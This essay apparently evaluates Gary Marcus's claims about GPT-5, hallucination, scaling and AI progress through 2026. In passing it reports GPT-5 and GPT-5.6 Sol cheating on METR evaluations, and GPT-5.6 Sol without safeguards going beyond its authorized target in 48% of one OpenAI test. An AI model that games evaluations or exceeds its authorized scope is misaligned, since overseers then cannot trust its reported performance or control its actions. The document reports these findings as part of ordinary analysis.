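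Chess allows a stricter test because its rules determine which moves are legal. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, computer science professor Acher used a simple four-move sequence to force both versions of GPT-5 into an illegal move, as he had done with models from GPT-3.5 to o3. He called it "a very specific example". Because he was looking for a failure, his test can't show how often GPT-5 breaks the rules in an ordinary game.

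*ChessBench* (2026), a report that Claude wrote in July from a public leaderboard, covers newer models. The leaderboard multiplies a model's share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. The limit for Claude Fable 5 was about 24%. The strongest player, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rating of 1149, roughly that of a casual player. These are poor results, because people who know the rules seldom try illegal moves such as moving a bishop through a pawn.

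The report concludes that LLMs don't keep an adequate model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But a player can pick a legal move from the list without any model of the board, and Opus still failed to give one 27% of the time. Something other than an inadequate model of the board must have caused those errors, possibly the format of the answer.

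Format makes a big difference in chess. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, an earlier post on Acher's blog, an old OpenAI model that only continued text played at a rating of about 1750, with illegal moves in 16% of games, while ChatGPT's GPT-4 was much more brittle. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes how the blogger Dynomight greatly improved GPT-4o's chess by giving it examples and having it repeat the earlier moves. If a new prompt can recover that much skill, the model probably has some way of tracking the board, but users can't rely on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander argues that human world models are also messy patterns of thought that only approximate the ideal when they work well.

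Marcus traces hallucination to the same gap. An LLM gives each possible next token a probability and continues with a likely one, and nothing in that step checks whether the sentence will be true. The likely answer for the capital of France is also the true one because many texts repeat it, but a false answer can be just as likely for facts that few texts mention. Marcus gives the example of LinkedIn's AI assistant, which falsely credited the reporter Kaya Yurieff with interviewing the YouTube star MrBeast, something a technology reporter could plausibly have done.

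In September 2025 OpenAI's Adam Kalai and colleagues offered a partly different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They agree that learning from text makes some errors unavoidable. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But they attribute the survival of hallucinations after later training to grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance. They propose deducting points for errors. With a deduction of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

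OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, suggest that willingness to guess matters a great deal. Without web search, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and it almost never declined to answer. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. It knew no more than o4-mini, yet it made about a third as many false statements. So developers can cut hallucination sharply without giving a model a better picture of the world, which loosens the link Marcus draws between the two. (An expert who passes on half the questions has other problems, and the full-size reasoning model still got 40% wrong.)

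Web search helps too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that, with browsing on and prompts typical of ChatGPT, 4.8% of the reasoning model's responses contained a major factual error, against 22% for o3. The fast model's figure was 11.6%, against 20.6% for GPT-4o. Marcus was right that "Hallucinations linger", since a major error in about one response in twenty is a lot for an expert. But he presented them as a fault that no model had eliminated, and on OpenAI's figures the best model's rate had fallen by more than three quarters since o3 came out in April.

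### Premise 4: an expert must be dependable

Marcus grants that human experts also make mistakes and that plenty of people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answers in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, that people invented computers to do such things reliably, and that he has no interest in an AGI "that can't do arithmetic". This is a reasonable standard for AGI, but "PhD-level" implies a comparison with a person. Marcus can't hold GPT-5 to the standard of a machine and also fault it for falling short of a human expert.

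He has a better reply in the same essay, where he writes that o3 hallucinates much more than attentive humans do. A model should be judged by how often it errs and, as with the maps, whether anyone can predict the errors. Even the best models of late 2026 miss some easy questions, and users have little warning of which ones.

Engineers would object that a system can be reliable even if one of its parts isn't. A short piece of ordinary code can reject every illegal chess move, and a calculator can do the multiplication. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a check catches nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of its answers are errors that get through. This objection succeeds in verifiable domains, which are fields such as formal mathematics and some programming where a machine can check whether an answer is right. For example, people can rely on a proof that a proof checker has accepted without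 having to trust its author.

This argument is much less convincing for legal advice or a medical history, where checking an answer may require another expert. A second model can help, but less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Code that rejects illegal moves still allows bad ones. Altman promised an expert in "anything", which includes the fields where checking an answer takes about as much expertise as giving it.

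### Premise 5: scaling is not enough, so AI needs symbols

The multiplication results give Marcus some support, because quadrupling the model's size to 2 billion parameters raised its accuracy on five-digit problems only from 83.5% to 85.2%. A calculator needs no training because its makers built in the algorithm. Marcus concluded that LLMs on their own would stay stuck, but that "Some kind of hybrid may well work".

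The evidence for that modest claim is good. Lawsen's Hanoi experiment was a small hybrid of this kind, in which a neural network wrote a program, made of explicit symbols, for a computer to carry out exactly. Marcus's defenders and critics disagree about whether LLMs with such tools count as neurosymbolic AI.

In August 2025 Marcus went further and called for systems that reason from "enduring representations of the world". His theory doesn't specify how to build them. In *Relations between Variables* he says a system must tell variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply an operation to any instance, and learn such relations from examples. He adds that some neural networks already do this in simple cases, and that better learning methods might extend this ability. A network could therefore meet his conditions without anyone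 coding the symbols by hand. The Arizona State and Apple studies don't show whether explicit world models would work better, because neither team tested a system that had them.

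## Did progress stall? The defenders' case and the record since GPT-5

The argument over GPT-5 mixed up three claims: that the model fell short of what OpenAI promised, that AI progress had slowed, and that scaling alone can't lead to AGI. Hardly anyone disputed that OpenAI had oversold the model. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AGI and was one of GPT-5's main defenders, wrote in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the release was botched and "overhyped quite a bit". But one oversold model is weak evidence that the whole field has slowed, and progress can be fast even if it doesn't come from scaling.

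Marcus made all three claims in August 2025, though he described a milder slowdown than the headlines did. He used "hitting a wall" to mean "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others".

### Marcus's seven forecasts

About two weeks before the launch, Marcus published seven forecasts in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. He expected the model to be "a lot better than GPT-4", but he also predicted the following:

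1. GPT-5 would still make stupid errors that are hard to predict. It did so within hours. The best models of late 2026 make far fewer, but they still miss some questions that people find easy.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, especially in long and complex cases. GPT-5's illegal chess moves fit this. In mathematics the forecast no longer describes the best models, one of which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.
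3. Hallucinations would be common and easy to induce. This was right about GPT-5, at least without web search. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus still calls LLMs unreliable, but he gives no error rate.
4. Programmers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other software, and agents built on it would misread what users wanted. This forecast has aged worst. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, has won the video game Slay the Spire by operating a computer.
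5. GPT-5 would not be AGI. It wasn't. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since claimed AGI for GPT-6 Astra, and Marcus disputes it.
6. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, would remain unsolved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected many cases of GPT-5 cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*. In a later test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. That is a big improvement on one test.
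7. LLMs would turn out to be only part of AGI, and within a decade the field would move from pure scaling to combining them with other techniques. It is too early to score this one.

Marcus's forecasts for GPT-5 held up well, but words like "still", "common" and "reliably" set no threshold. A model that gets half its answers wrong and one that gets a twentieth wrong could both satisfy most of the list. Marcus disclosed that he had copied nearly all of it from a December 2022 post about GPT-4, changing the model number. The reuse is evidence that the faults had lasted, but forecasts this loose can't show whether they were shrinking. On launch day Marcus wrote that none of the problems appeared to have been solved. That was true, but it doesn't mean progress had slowed.

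### The defenders' case in August 2025

Mowshowitz's title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model and, in his view, a good app and lucky timing led people to overrate it. He thought people underrated GPT-5 because they judged it by the fast model instead of the reasoning versions, which he considered the best of their class. They also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 as it was in 2023, forgetting that o1 and o3 had already delivered most of the gains in between.

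He quotes several people who agreed. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the year from April 2024 to April 2025 had brought a bigger jump than GPT-3 to GPT-4. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that the pace looks different depending on whether someone compares fast, cheap models or slow, expensive ones.

The Financial Times had quoted Marcus calling GPT-5 the "central icon of the entire scaling approach". Mowshowitz objected that GPT-5 was not a giant scaled-up model. OpenAI was short of computing capacity, and Altman said it had aimed instead for a smart model that was cheap to run. If so, GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling.

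Two organizations had measured AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (by how long human experts take) that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly in software.

| Model | Released | Epoch AI index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
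| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 11 hours or more |

Epoch AI's index scores support Mowshowitz's main point. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but o3 had already gained 21 of those points. Users who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore saw a much larger improvement than those who had followed each release.

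When GPT-5 launched, METR estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, lower than in the table, and GPT-4's at 5.4 minutes, higher than in the table. METR (2026) revised both figures in January after adding longer tasks. Using the original figures, Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon had grown 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was a few months longer, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

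Marcus's narrower complaint, that GPT-5 was "barely better" than Grok 4, holds up well. METR originally estimated a time horizon of 109 minutes for Grok 4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, with error ranges that overlap almost completely. But Grok 4 was only a month old when GPT-5 launched, so the small gap between them doesn't show that progress had stalled.

A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean a model can do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. That made it much less dependable than the expert Altman had promised.

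By mid-2026 the models had become too capable for the test, which METR considers unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the model's cheating was counted. eWeek (2026) reported an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Even the lower figure is three times GPT-5's from eleven months earlier, which matches the long-term pace of about one doubling every seven months.

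### Newport's article and the source of the gains

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, sided with Marcus in a New Yorker article that August. Marcus wrote that, "to my immense satisfaction," the magazine had joined his team. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI making them bigger and training them on more text. He said this approach brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, so the labs turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a faster one, and expected only incremental gains.

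His history fits Epoch AI's data. On its index, the best models without a reasoning mode gained about 6 points a year, while reasoning models gained 14. GPT-4.5, a very large model without a reasoning mode, scored 138 in February 2025, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. Epoch AI dates the index's acceleration to about April 2024, roughly when the labs began to emphasize reasoning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

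But Newport's forecast was wrong. In the ten months after GPT-5, the best score on the index rose by more than 12 points, which is over half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about a third of the time.

The slowdown in ordinary scaling supports Marcus's claim that *pure* scaling was running out, but the rapid progress of the methods that replaced it refutes the idea that AI had stalled. The labs can also argue that reasoning models improve with more computing power, so they are still scaling, but in a different way. Whether Marcus was right about scaling therefore depends partly on how broadly the term is defined.

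Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones, even though the newer models scored higher on benchmarks. There was some evidence for this gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR also found that an AI agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

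### Marcus's own yardstick

Marcus had chosen the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark to make his point about GPT-5. Its puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, which suits his argument about distribution shift. GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Grok 4 about 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, though Grok 4 cost about three to five times as much per task.

Newer systems soon scored much higher. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a more elaborate system built on Gemini 3 Pro.

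ARC Prize then released a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It names one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", which is close to Marcus's diagnosis.

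GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, and in one set of those runs it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra tracked each game in its own compact notation, which included coordinates, rules and planned moves.

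Marcus was impressed. After campaigning for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and used them. But he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Astra's skill at the games is real but depends a lot on the test conditions. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the other preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

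### Is it symbolic AI?

Critics including Siqi Chen, a technology entrepreneur, and Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, accuse Marcus of relabelling the successes of neural networks as symbolic AI. His record partly answers this, because it shows he didn't invent his position after the fact. He was defending symbols in 2001, and in December 2022 he forecast that LLMs would be one part of a solution that would also include "explicit tools for reasoning and planning".

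The charge is stronger for Astra. ARC Prize describes a separate setup in which Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. That setup is clearly a hybrid. But in the main test, the notation was just text that the model produced. If code-like notes are enough to make a system symbolic, almost any success could count as support for Marcus's view.

He had also asked for more than useful notes. In July 2025 he predicted that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Outsiders can't check whether Astra has such a design, because OpenAI has revealed little about how it works. If Astra is an LLM with better training, it supports Marcus's belief that reasoning needs symbols and undermines his belief that they require a new architecture. (His older conditions, from *The Algebraic Mind*, allowed for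 a network that learns to handle symbols by itself.)

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's design, its training, the procedure or the failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a step toward AGI or just a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. His complaint was fair, because even if the proofs are correct, nobody can judge the method's reliability without knowing how often it fails.

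On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The communities around Lean and its library, mathlib, verified the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that forecasters on Metaculus had been expecting a proof in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected one in the 2040s.

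In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were misreading it. He argued that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work and that current AI could not have done it alone. The work had also relied on Lean and on mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no equivalent in most fields. He compared it to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

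Alpöge, in an account Mowshowitz quotes, gives Claude more credit. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and led the work to the right analogous problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus also wrote that he hadn't heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof, but Alpöge describes new ideas and singles out one step, suggested by Claude, that he expects to astonish other mathematicians.

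A result from the month before makes human guidance look even less essential. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Researchers had widely assumed that solving it would take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned that assumption, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Marcus may still be right that the Riemann hypothesis needed Alpöge, but he can't treat the need for a guide as a general limit on AI mathematics.

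His point about verification still holds, because people and machines can also check a proof about an algorithm. It is a better argument than the comparison with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Claude is a general-purpose model, and the methods that improved its mathematics may work wherever a computer can test the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew this conclusion from the Riemann proof and noted that "make AI better at making AI" is among the things people can test.

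Marcus can fairly claim to have predicted this pattern. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he suggested, under "Low confidence", that models like o1 might do well on tasks with good synthetic data but be only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they agree with Marcus about where AI is weak but not that progress has stalled.

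### The bet with Miles Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage also made a bet on how many of ten listed tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

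Seven of the tasks are to follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate biographies, master almost any new video game, write legal briefs without invented cases, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turn written mathematical proofs into formal ones. The other three are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays, and make Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must manage at least one of those three.

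Marcus had predicted that no system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, judged him correct and said that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On 3 September 2026, in his post about Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks.

That was already debatable for video games. Astra had just learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the bet requires "almost any" new game, and these are a narrow selection.

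Formal proofs are probably the next closest. Alpöge and Claude formalized their whole argument in Lean "without assumptions", and Marcus gives its length as 250,000 pages. But they were formalizing their own proof, with an expert involved throughout. The bet requires an AI to formalize papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all 20, and one formalization, even a very large one, doesn't show that an AI can do that.

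The 3-SAT algorithm came a month after Marcus's statement and could qualify as the Nobel-caliber discovery if the judges count theoretical computer science as science. If it does qualify, Brundage could win without a prize-worthy book or screenplay, but AI would have to complete all seven other tasks.
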